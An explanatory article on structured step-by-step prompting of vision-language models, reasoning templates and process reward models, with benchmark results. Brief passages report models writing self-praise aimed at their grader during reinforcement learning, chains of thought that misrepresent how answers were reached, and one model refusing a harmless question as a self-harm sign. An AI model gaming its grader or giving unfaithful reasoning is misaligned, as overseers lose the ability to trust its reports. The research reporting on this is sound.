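# Structured step-by-step prompting of multimodal language models and the supervision of their reasoning steps

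## What is structured step-by-step prompting, and what does it mean to supervise steps?

Structured step-by-step prompting means getting a vision-language model to answer a question about an image in a fixed series of named parts, such as a description of the image, then the reasoning, then a conclusion. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. The usual baseline is direct answering, in which the model answers with no written reasoning. An answer in parts is longer and slower, but a person or another model can check each part. Supervising the steps means using those checks to train a model or to choose among its answers, instead of looking only at whether the final answer is right.

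Suppose a bar chart shows 40 for 2023 and 50 for 2024, and a question asks for the percentage rise. The rise is 10 and the starting value is 40, so the answer is 10/40, or 25%. Even this easy question requires two abilities, reading numbers off a picture and doing arithmetic with them, and a model can fail at either.

### From pixels to words

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word, and represents each one as a list of numbers (a vector). An image must also be turned into vectors before the model can use it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on multimodal language models, describes the usual design as a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects the two. In the most common version, the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It then adjusts each vector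 using the others, so that the vector carries information about the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels. The adjusted vectors are called visual tokens.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The model then averages neighbouring patches to form a 16-by-16 grid and passes the resulting 256 visual tokens to the language model. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If the bar chart filled such an image and its axis ran from 0 to 60, the gap between a bar of 50 and a bar of 55 would be little more than the height of one square. A vector can hold detail about what lies inside its square, so this coarse grid does not make a misreading inevitable. Other models compress less. According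 to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) by the Qwen Team, Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image.

The visual tokens join the tokens of the question in a single sequence, and the language model continues it. It writes one token, adds that token to the sequence, and uses the lengthened sequence to write the next. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models cheaper to run, expresses the probability of a whole answer as a product:

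$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $F^v$ stands for the visual tokens, $F^t$ for the tokens of the question and any instructions, $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of the answer, and $L$ for the answer's length. The model produces each token based on everything to the right of the vertical bar, which includes the image and every word it has already written.

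The image part of the sequence does not grow. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers leave the visual tokens out of the training loss, so the model learns to produce only text. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a survey, contrasts this arrangement, in which the model encodes the image once and then reasons only in language, with newer systems that produce or alter images as they reason. In the text-only arrangement, the model can reuse a number from the chart only by drawing on the fixed visual tokens or its own earlier text.

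### Chain of thought and "Let's think step by step"

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which studied text-only models. They put a few worked examples, usually eight, in the prompt. Each had a question, a written-out solution and an answer, and the model followed the same pattern on a new question. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems.

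They also tried examples with the reasoning placed after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. This is unsurprising given the formula above, since a token can depend only on the tokens before it. Having the model write a row of dots instead of the reasoning did not help either, which suggests that the content of the intermediate text mattered and not just its length.

Writing worked examples takes effort, and a few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a single sentence could replace them. Their sentence is the best-known zero-shot instruction, meaning a request given without examples. The method calls the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the opening of an answer, "Let's think step by step," which the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt combines the first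 prompt, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. A small program then takes the first number in the completion, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. The second call is necessary because the instruction, unlike worked examples, does not show where the answer should appear or in what form.

With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The instruction did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions. Its wording made a large difference. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen opening sentences on MultiArith, and those that encouraged reasoning scored from 45.7% to 78.7%, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below the result with no added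 sentence.

These numbers are now dated. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight newer models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times per condition, and compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. Models without built-in reasoning improved on average by between 4.4% and 13.5%, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. For the three reasoning models, which already work through a problem before answering, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3% to a gain of 3.1%, and answers took 20% to 80% longer. Many of the models without built-in reasoning also wrote steps when the prompt gave no instruction either way. Vision-language models are now divided in the same way; the Qwen Team, for example, releases Qwen3-VL in "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants. Whether an answer contains steps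 thus depends less and less on the prompt. Kojima's sentence also doesn't specify what the steps should look like.

### Free chains, templates, stages and steps

A direct answer to the bar-chart question is just the number:

> 25%.

A free chain of thought might run like this:

> The value went from 40 to 50, so it grew by 10. Ten is a quarter of 40, so the rise is 25%.

A staged answer has the same content in labelled parts:

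> Description: The chart has two bars, 40 for 2023 and 50 for 2024.
>
> Reasoning: The increase is 50 − 40 = 10. Relative to the 2023 value, that is 10 / 40 = 0.25.
>
> Conclusion: The figure rose by 25%.

The free chain has no set content or order. The model could have skipped the two readings, or stated 25% first and justified it afterwards. The staged answer follows a reasoning template, a list of named parts that every answer must contain in a fixed order. For example, *LLaVA-CoT* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) trained a vision-language model to write a summary, a caption, reasoning and a conclusion. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) applied the idea to text alone. It named the steps of a chain and defined their inputs and outputs in a Python-based notation, to make the chain easier to observe and analyse.

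If a model trained on staged answers beats a model that answers directly, the gain could come from writing any steps at all, from the fixed structure, or from the extra training. To find out which, researchers have to vary one of these while holding the others constant.

A stage also differs from a step. A stage is a part of the answer defined by its function, such as describing the image. A step is the unit that receives one label or score, and the marker decides how large it is. In the three-stage answer above, the reasoning stage contains a subtraction and a division, which count as two steps if the marker judges them separately. The description could count as one step or as one step per bar. If it counts as one step, labeling it "wrong" would not show which bar the model had misread.

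In practice, steps are short. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 400,000 solutions to image questions. The solutions average 5.6 steps, each about 23 words long.

Now suppose the model misreads the taller bar:

> Description: The chart has two bars, 40 for 2023 and 55 for 2024.
>
> Reasoning: The increase is 55 − 40 = 15. Relative to the 2023 value, that is 15 / 40 = 0.375.
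>
> Conclusion: The figure rose by 37.5%.

The arithmetic is correct. The only original error is in the description, and it carries through the rest of the answer. Xu and colleagues say that a model that has introduced a wrong conclusion typically continues along the flawed path because it writes token by token.

It need not, though, because the visual tokens are still there and still show a bar of 50. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates the possibilities with a text problem in which a girl starts with 5 apples and buys 3 more. The experimenters alter a step so that she buys 7. The model may carry the wrong total of 12 forward, stop and correct the number, or continue with 8 as if the altered step were not there. In the last case, the written step had no visible influence on the answer.

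### Supervising outcomes and supervising steps

Outcome supervision trains a model, or selects among its answers, based only on whether the final answer is right. In the bar chart example, an answer of 25% passes and an answer of 37.5% fails. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such signals as easy to produce at scale wherever a program can check the answer, but sparse, because they do not show which step caused a failure.

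Process supervision means judging the individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each line of a model's maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They argue that this feedback is more precise because it shows exactly where an error is. In the misread answer, a developer could tell from the mark against the description that the model had gone wrong in reading the chart.

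The division 15/40 is harder to mark because the arithmetic is correct but the result is false as a statement about the chart. Lightman's team used no labels after the first wrong step, which avoids the problem, whereas Wang and colleagues supervised every step.

Outcome and process supervision differ most when wrong steps lead to a correct answer. Suppose the model misjudges the scale of the axis and reads the bars as 20 and 25. It then calculates a rise of 5 on a base of 20, or 25%, which is correct. Outcome supervision rewards this answer in full, while process supervision would mark both readings wrong.

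People cannot mark every answer a model writes, so researchers train another model to do it. A process reward model takes the question, the image if there is one, and the solution so far, and scores each step. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole response. Comparing complete answers requires combining the step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct, while VisualPRM averages them by default. If the misread answer scored 0.2 for its description and 0.9 for each of the other two stages, the product would be 0.16 and the average 0.67, so averaging would penalize a single bad reading much less.

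The simplest use of such a score is Best-of-N. The model writes N different answers to the same question, a scorer rates them, and the system keeps the highest-rated one. Wang and colleagues set N to 8. If three of eight answers to the bar-chart question contain the misreading and five do not, a good scorer picks one of the five, and the model does not change. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, list this as a use at the time of answering. The other main use is in training, where step scores serve as rewards that change the model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, step rewards give denser feedback than outcome rewards, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier for the model in training to exploit.

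### Better answers and errors one can find

Wei and colleagues stated two hopes for this approach in 2022. The first is that writing out steps produces better answers, because the model can spend more computation on problems that need more of it. The second is that steps make errors easier to locate, because the text may show where the reasoning went wrong. In the bar chart example, the hope is that a model that writes down 40 and 50 before dividing will reach 25% more often. A person who sees only a direct answer of 37.5% can tell that it is wrong but not why. If the model writes out its steps, the person can compare them with the chart and easily see that it read 50 as 55.

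A template might make mistakes easier to find without changing accuracy, or it might raise accuracy while the written steps remain a poor guide to what went wrong. Readers therefore cannot infer from a benchmark score that errors can be located, or from a readable chain that the answers are better.

An early experiment on text problems found that two models with similar final-answer accuracy differed in how often their reasoning contained faulty steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared a model trained only on whether its GSM8K answers were right with one trained to imitate solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong 23.5% and 22.3% of the time, respectively. Human raters then checked solutions that had reached the right answer and found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained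 model's solutions and 11.4% of the other's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Depending on whether one or both of them had to object, the first figure ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%. But a test of final answers alone would not have shown this gap. Lightman's team did find a difference in final answers on harder competition mathematics, where their process reward model picked out correct solutions more often than one trained on outcomes.

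*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents rare cases, under ordinary prompts, in which the written reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer. It concludes that a chain of thought is better suited to flagging unreliable answers than to certifying correct ones. For example, if a description wrongly puts the 2024 bar at 55, that is enough reason to distrust the 37.5% that follows. But even if the description correctly gives 40 and 50, the model may not have used those numbers to get its answer of 25%.

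## What do reasoning templates contain, and how is a model made to follow one?

The simplest reasoning templates have two parts, thinking and answer. The model writes its reasoning between a pair of think tags, which mark where the passage starts and ends. It then puts the answer between answer tags or in a box, made with a typesetting command that a program can easily find. For example, *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds to every training question an instruction to reason in an "internal monologue" and then box the final answer. A program can grade the boxed answer without interpreting anything else. The tags do not organise the reasoning itself, which remains free-form.

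### Named stages and numbered steps

Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026), in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, use a prompt that divides the answer into three headed sections: caption, reasoning and conclusion. In the caption, the model must describe the image and "transcribe all text that appears in the image", which matters for charts and scanned pages. The model then works towards an answer in the reasoning section and states it in the conclusion. They split the answer this way so they could check perception separately from reasoning.

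LLaVA-CoT, the model that Xu and colleagues trained, writes a summary before these three parts. The summary outlines how the model will answer the question, for example by reading both bars and then dividing the increase by the earlier value. The caption is narrower than in Sharma's prompt because it covers only what is relevant to the question. This keeps it short, but it will lack any detail the model wrongly treats as irrelevant. The user is meant to see only the conclusion, which can be brief or detailed as the user prefers.

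Xu and colleagues designed the summary and the fixed order because they found that existing models tended to state a conclusion early and justify it afterwards, or to start answering before working out what the question was. In one of their examples, the question contained the words "the person is gonna cry". Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the model they later trained, treated these words as a sign that the questioner might self-harm and refused to answer.

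*LlamaV-o1* (2025) builds on LLaVA-CoT and focuses more on what happens within the reasoning stage. Its model first learns to summarise its approach and write a caption based on the question, then to reason in several steps. The accompanying benchmark has just over 1,000 questions and 4,173 reference steps, or about four steps per question.

A template of numbered steps marks where each step begins and ends but does not specify what it contains. Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, divided their model's output into blocks headed "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. The same format suits a two-line chart question and a long geometry problem, and a program can easily find each step to score. But the numbers do not show what each step does, so a reader looking for the place where the model read the chart may have to go through every step.

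### Leaving the thinking free

Other developers avoid prescribing the reasoning. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a family of open vision-language models with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every question. The prompt describes the thinking section as a "stream of consciousness" in which the model should explore, test hypotheses and backtrack where necessary. The answer section has stricter rules. It must make sense to someone who has not read the thinking, and it must contain exactly one boxed result if the question has a definite answer.

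The expected gain is flexibility. Sarch's team trained copies of one model on six different categories of task and measured how much reasoning each wrote. The average was 1,983 words for spatial and action tasks, 1,593 for charts and documents, and only 76 for questions of knowledge and recognition. Another language model, acting as a judge, found backtracking in 48% of the reasoning from the copy trained on science and maths, compared with an average of 27%. Sharma's trained model averaged between 69 and 94 tokens per answer, depending on the subject, but the models and questions differ, so only the scale of these numbers is comparable.

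A fixed order also has no obvious place for rechecking the image. Suppose the model has written 55 in its caption and detects during the arithmetic that the bar stops at 50. In free-form reasoning it can correct the number and continue, but in a staged answer it would have to contradict its caption from inside the reasoning stage. Training on examples without such corrections gives it little practice at that.

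The template puts each kind of claim in a known place. Without it, someone looking for a misread bar in a chart has to search all 1,593 words of free-form reasoning. That reasoning may well already start with perception. The judge in the Vero study found perception followed by reasoning in 84% of the traces from the copy trained on spatial tasks, against an average of 73%. For models like these, a caption stage may be more useful for making the perceived details easy to find than for making perception come first.

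### Securing the format by instruction alone

The easiest way to make a model follow a format is to describe it in the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested their four-part prompt this way on two models they had not trained. They used six benchmarks, leaving out the tasks that tested only perception. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 71.8 to 74.1. The average for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct stayed at 56.9, because gains on some benchmarks offset a fall from 63.8 to 56.0 on another. They concluded that prompting alone is not enough for the weaker model.

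Even capable models do not follow such prompts perfectly. Xu's team used GPT-4o to write training data and reminded it in the prompt not to forget the conclusion's closing tag, but they still screened the output for format errors.

Larger models don't always follow a template more closely. Sharma and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, had more trouble keeping strictly to the three sections than the 7-billion version. On commonsense questions, the template lowered the larger model's accuracy from 66.2% to 41.8% and the smaller one's from 57.6% to 53.4%. Some of the larger model's drop may reflect formatting errors rather than worse reasoning, because a grading program that looks for the answer under the conclusion heading can mark a correct answer wrong if the heading is missing. Sarch and colleagues had a similar problem with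 a model that followed instructions poorly, so on three benchmarks they used a second language model to extract its answers.

### Fine-tuning on answers written to the template

Developers can instead train the model on finished examples. Usually, a stronger model writes answers in the required format, and the weaker model learns to reproduce them. LLaVA-CoT, first posted in 2024, is a well-documented case.

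Xu's team collected about 99,000 image questions from ten existing datasets. The largest shares were general visual conversations (31,300), charts (17,200) and questions requiring outside knowledge (16,100), and the rest covered subjects such as geometry, science diagrams and scanned documents. They gave GPT-4o each image, its question and the correct answer, and had it write the four stages so that the conclusion matched that answer. They discarded samples that broke the format, then used a language model to remove refusals and samples whose conclusions disagreed with the known answer. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on the remaining samples, going through the data three times. The trained model produced all four stages in one pass, with no instructions about format.

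The filters checked the format and the conclusion, but not the caption or the reasoning. GPT-4o also had the answer before it started writing, so it could have misread both bars, fitted the arithmetic to the known 25% and still passed every check. *LlamaV-o1* gives some idea of how much a closer inspection might find. It also used GPT-4o to write reasoning steps for its benchmark, but human reviewers then checked them and corrected over 25% of the data. This is not an error rate, because some of the corrections added missing steps or improved clarity. GPT-4o was also given different prompts in the two cases.

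Averaged over six benchmarks, training raised the base model's score by 5.8 points. The averages for the base model and three trained versions were:

| What the model was trained on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (base model) | 56.6 |
| The original questions and answers | 59.0 |
| The four-part answers with the tags removed | 60.9 |
| The four-part answers with the tags | 62.4 |

One table caption in the paper attributes the last score to a version that also searched among candidate stages while answering, but a later table lists the same figures for the model without search. The search version scored 65.5.

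### What the LLaVA-CoT ablations separate

In an ablation, which removes or changes one part of a method to see what it contributed, training on the original answers accounted for 2.4 points of the 5.8-point gain, so a good part of the gain required no newly written reasoning. Familiar material probably helped, since AI2D, a collection of questions about science diagrams, is one of the six benchmarks and also supplied 11,400 of the training samples. The model trained on original answers scored 81.2 on AI2D, higher than the full LLaVA-CoT at 78.7. On MM-Vet, which calls for more detailed responses, the model trained on original answers scored 49.9, down from the base model's 57.6.

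Replacing the original answers with GPT-4o's text added the next 1.9 points. This changed several things at once, since the model now wrote steps, imitated a stronger model's prose and followed a fixed order. Adding the tags gave the last 1.5 points. Xu and colleagues call the tags essential, but this comparison tests only the labels, because the training text without them still ran from summary to caption to reasoning to conclusion. They also report single scores with no margin of error, and the effect of the tags varied by ability. On MMStar, a benchmark that tests six abilities separately, the tags raised the science and technology score from 38.0 to 44.8 but left maths almost unchanged, at 64.0 with tags and 64.4 without.

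Two further experiments help clarify the middle step, using the reasoning-only benchmarks on which the base model averaged 56.9 and LLaVA-CoT 63.1. In the first, Xu's team split the GPT-4o text into separate tasks, such as captioning and summarising, so that the model saw all of it in training but did not write it out before answering. This model averaged 57.7. Training on GPT-4o's text therefore helped little by itself, and most of the benefit depended on the model writing the parts in sequence.

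In the second experiment they shuffled the order of the stages, and the average was 58.2. Order evidently matters, but the test does not show which part of it does. Half of the possible orders of four stages put the conclusion before the reasoning, so the model answers directly and explains afterwards. Wei and colleagues found that reasoning placed after the answer does not help text-only models. Moving only the summary, or only the caption, would have been more informative.

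Xu's team did not train a comparison model on unstructured chains of thought from GPT-4o for the same 99,000 questions. It is therefore unclear how much of LLaVA-CoT's advantage comes from the four stages and how much from writing any reasoning before the answer.

Sharma and colleagues come closer to such a test. They use self-training, in which a model learns from its own successful answers, so no stronger model is needed. They chose it partly to save money, noting that 6,000 detailed image descriptions from a proprietary model can cost more than $200. When they kept every three-part answer with a correct conclusion, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 49.8% on language questions and 62.4% on commonsense questions. STaR, an earlier self-training method that uses rationales without this template, reached 48.8% and 65.0%, so the template alone brought no consistent gain. Results rose to 60.7% and 69.5% when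 they also discarded answers whose captions failed an automatic comparison with the image. STaR differs in other ways, notably in showing the model the correct answer as a hint, but the template seems to have helped mainly by making the captions available for checking.

The caption stage also did not make LLaVA-CoT much better at visual perception. On MMStar, its maths score was 18.8 points above the base model's, while its score for fine-grained perception rose from 46.4 to 46.8. The misread bar is a perception error, and for such errors the template may help a person find the mistake more than it helps the model avoid it.

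### Rewarding the format

Reinforcement learning offers another route. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Developers can include the format in the reward. Liu and colleagues use

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ scores the boxed answer against the known one and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ scores whether the response has the required tags and box. A correct, well-formed response earns 1.0. If the answer is correctly boxed but the think tags are missing, the response earns 0.9, and a wrong answer in perfect format earns 0.1. With these weights, good formatting can never lift a wrong answer above a correct one.

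The small weight can be misleading, because this kind of training does not use the reward directly. The model writes a group of answers, eight in this case, and the training program compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Liu and colleagues point out that the format term has no effect when all the answers in a group have the same format score. It adds the same amount to each reward, so subtracting the mean removes it. The format reward therefore stops affecting training once the model reliably follows the template.

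If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one also breaks the format, seven rewards are 0.1 and one is 0. The mean is 0.0875 and the standard deviation about 0.033, so the malformed answer gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others +0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of 0.1 into a strong training signal, and seven wrong answers are reinforced for following the format. Liu's team avoids this by training only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

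Sarch and colleagues weight format at 0.2 and accuracy at 0.8 in the reward. A response scores zero for format if it breaks the structure or leaves the thinking section empty. It scores a half if the question has a definite answer and the response contains no box or more than one. A separate length penalty starts 2,048 tokens before the limit and reaches −1 at the limit, which cancels the reward for a correct and well-formed answer. None of these rules assesses the quality of the thinking, so a single word between the think tags would satisfy the format check.

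Deng and colleagues also reward the content of steps. Their reward has separate terms for step format, answer format, the correctness of important steps and the correctness of the answer. Answer correctness has a weight of 2 and the other terms have a weight of 1. Trying other weights changed no benchmark score by more than 0.6 points. But they never set a format weight to zero, so the test does not show whether the format terms were needed. The model had already trained on 187,000 worked solutions before this stage. If it had learned the format from them, the format terms would have cancelled out in most groups whatever their weight.

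Training for one format can also worsen answers that need a different one. Sarch's team trained a model on 500,000 questions with definite answers and extracted the text between the answer tags. The model began giving terse replies to everything, and its average on captioning and instruction-following benchmarks fell from 64.8 to 26.8. Adding guidance to the system prompt and using the boxed format raised the average to 47.7. It recovered fully, to 70.6, only when they added open-ended tasks graded by a language model.

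In early runs, models started producing text addressed to the grader. One response included an explanation for its missing box, and others included claims that they met every requirement. The developers stopped this by having the grader give its lowest score to any response containing self-praise or self-assessment.

### How reliably do trained models comply?

Xu and colleagues report seeing no case in which LLaVA-CoT broke its four-stage format after training. This is plausible, since they had removed every malformed example from the training data, but they do not say how many outputs they examined. Sharma and colleagues also give no compliance rate for the 13-billion-parameter model that struggled with their prompt. Training clearly makes models follow a format more reliably than prompting does, but without these rates the size of the difference is unknown. A program could easily compute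 them by checking for the tags, and they would show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from answers that the grader could not read.

Even if a model always followed the template, that would not tell us much about whether each stage does its job. In one of Xu's examples, LLaVA-CoT is asked how much a bottle of Merlot and a bottle of Cabernet cost together, and its response has all four stages in the right order but gives the wrong answer. The summary contains a plan to find the two prices and add them, and the caption correctly lists them as $139.99 and $109.99. The reasoning picks out the right pair and states that adding them will give the total, but never does the sum. The conclusion is 149.99, which is $99.99 too low.

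## Does asking for steps make answers about images more accurate?

Writing steps first usually makes vision-language models more accurate at maths, science and comparisons between several images, but less accurate at counting objects, locating them and judging how they are arranged in space. It is less clear how much a fixed structure adds, because few researchers have directly compared steps with and without set stages, and the gains they report range from almost nothing to nearly 5 points. Extra training can change accuracy more than either written steps or a fixed structure, though much of the gain from training does not depend on written steps.

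### Steps of any kind, by task

Research on text-only models gives a reason to expect that asking for steps will help with some image tasks more than others. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between answers with written steps (chains of thought) and direct answers. Writing steps raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, by 12.3 points on maths and by 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the response contained an equals sign.

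Sprague's team also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving them. Steps helped mainly with execution, though a dedicated solver program did it better. In the bar chart example, execution is the subtraction and the division, so steps should help a model get from 40 and 50 to 25%. The experiments used only text, so they cannot show whether steps help a model read the bars.

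Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, made the comparison with images. They gave 14 models without built-in reasoning 12 kinds of task, most of them with 200 questions. One prompt asked for the answer directly. The other asked the model to reason first in an "internal monologue" between think tags. Averaged over the models, the clearest changes were:

| Kind of question | Change when the model wrote steps |
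|---|---|
| Maths | +6.1% |
| Comparing several images | +4.9% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Locating an object | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

On logic puzzles and algorithmic puzzles, the larger models tended to gain and the smaller ones often lost.

One of the maths questions shows a diagram in which four angles, labelled x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, lie along a straight line. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, chose 168 when it answered directly. With steps, it wrote

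$$\frac{x}{6} + \frac{x}{4} + \frac{x}{3} + \frac{x}{2} = 180$$

and correctly solved this for x = 144. The labels are easy to read and the difficulty lies in the algebra, so this is the kind of question on which Sprague's results would predict a gain.

Counting is different because it depends mostly on seeing every object. When asked how many items an image contained, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed the objects before giving a total, but it still missed two of the nine and answered 7.

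When given several images, models tended to describe each one in turn and then reason from the descriptions. The models wrote these descriptions without a template, but they are similar to a caption stage.

The figure for locating objects is less certain than the others. Both of Jin's prompts for this task required a boxed option letter, although the task has no lettered options, and also coordinates in a different format. The step-by-step prompt added think tags to these conflicting requirements, so some of the loss may come from badly formatted answers.

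### Spatial questions

The most detailed evidence that asking for steps lowers accuracy comes from questions about space, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested seventeen models on thirteen multiple-choice benchmarks. Seven of the benchmarks mostly cover two-dimensional relations within one image, such as left and right. The other six involve depth, several viewpoints or movement.

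The plain prompt told the model that it was a spatial-reasoning assistant and that it solves the user's question. The second prompt added an instruction to output the thinking process between think tags and then the final answer between answer tags. For models that developers had already trained to reason, Kancheti's team used the reasoning prompt from each model's own training. They also ran both prompts on four more GPT models, which the table includes:

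| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52 | 55.95 | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68 | 59.68 | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11 | 64.50 | −2.61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81 | 42.23 | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39 | 61.91 | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33 | 37.18 | −1.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35 | 62.26 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05 | 65.55 | +0.50 |
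| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40 | 67.79 | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65 | 69.00 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78 | 69.86 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86 | 60.63 | −1.23 |

Kancheti and colleagues report an average loss of 3%. The seven open models in the table lost slightly less, 2.5 points on average. Two of those models could not drop much because they already scored close to the 38.8% expected from random guessing, and LLaVA-1.6-7B did no better than that with either prompt.

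Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks when asked for steps. Its accuracy fell most on a set of questions about depth and distance, from 83.8% to 76.1%. Formatting probably explains little of this, because a language model matched each response to one of the options without relying on particular tags. When GPT-4o redid the matching for one model's responses, its results agreed almost perfectly with the original ones.

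The differences are close to zero for the GPT models, possibly because the plain prompt does not forbid reasoning. Meincke's team found that many models write steps without being asked, and a model that writes steps under both prompts would show little difference between them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of asking for steps, which may be smaller than the effect of writing them.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer open model with built-in reasoning, averaged 66.1% with the plain prompt and 65.4% with the request for steps. The request had larger effects on some individual benchmarks, lowering the model's score on BLINK from 66.7% to 59.1% and raising it on SpatialBench from 62.9% to 67.9%.

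Kancheti's team then replaced every image with a solid grey one of the same size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.6% with the plain prompt and 37.5% with the step-by-step prompt, about the same as guessing. Seven of the eight reasoning models built from it scored between 41% and 45%. The grey images gave no information about the answers, so these models must have used clues in the questions and options.

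A second version of the test added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was always the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time with the plain prompt but only 43.4% of the time when asked for steps. The eight reasoning models chose it between 5.6% and 47.7% of the time. When one of them, ViGoRL, was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, it described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image, gave coordinates for it and answered that the cave was below the trees.

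Written steps read like a report of what the model saw, unlike a bare answer of "below". Anyone who could see the image would notice at once that there is no cave, but a person or program supervising the model from the text alone would have no reason to object.

Most of this evidence comes from free chains of thought. Jin's prompts and Kancheti's standard prompt separate the thinking from the answer but leave the thinking unstructured, so they do not show whether a template with a separate description stage would do better or worse. Results from GThinker, one of the reasoning models, suggest that structure may help. It averaged 62.5% with its own prompt, which tells it to tag each visual cue it relies on and check those cues before concluding, and 59.6% with the simpler one. But GThinker was trained on the first format, and familiarity could account for the whole difference.

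### Staged prompts in 2023

Researchers first tested staged prompts on image questions soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a method they called "Description then Decision" on Winoground, a set of 400 puzzles. Each puzzle has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one puzzle, "water is on and under a vessel" describes a cruise ship with pools on its deck, and "a vessel is on and under water" describes a submarine.

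In the text test, the model saw one image and had to pick between the two captions. The plain prompt labelled the captions A and B and told the model to choose one. The staged prompt added two sentences: "First, describe the image information relevant to the question. Then, provide your answer." In the image test, the model saw both images and had to pick the one that fitted a caption. The staged prompt added the same two sentences.

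A puzzle counted as correct in the text test only if the model chose correctly for both images, and in the image test only if it chose correctly for both captions. The group score required success in both tests. GPT-4V's results were:

| Prompt | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.25 | 46.25 | 39.25 |
| Description, then decision | 75.25 | 68.75 | 58.75 |
| Human participants | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |

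Wu and colleagues describe the 19.5-point rise in the group score as a 50% improvement, measured relative to the starting score. The largest gain came in the image test, where the model had to compare two images. This fits Jin's later finding that asking for steps helps when a model is given several images at once.

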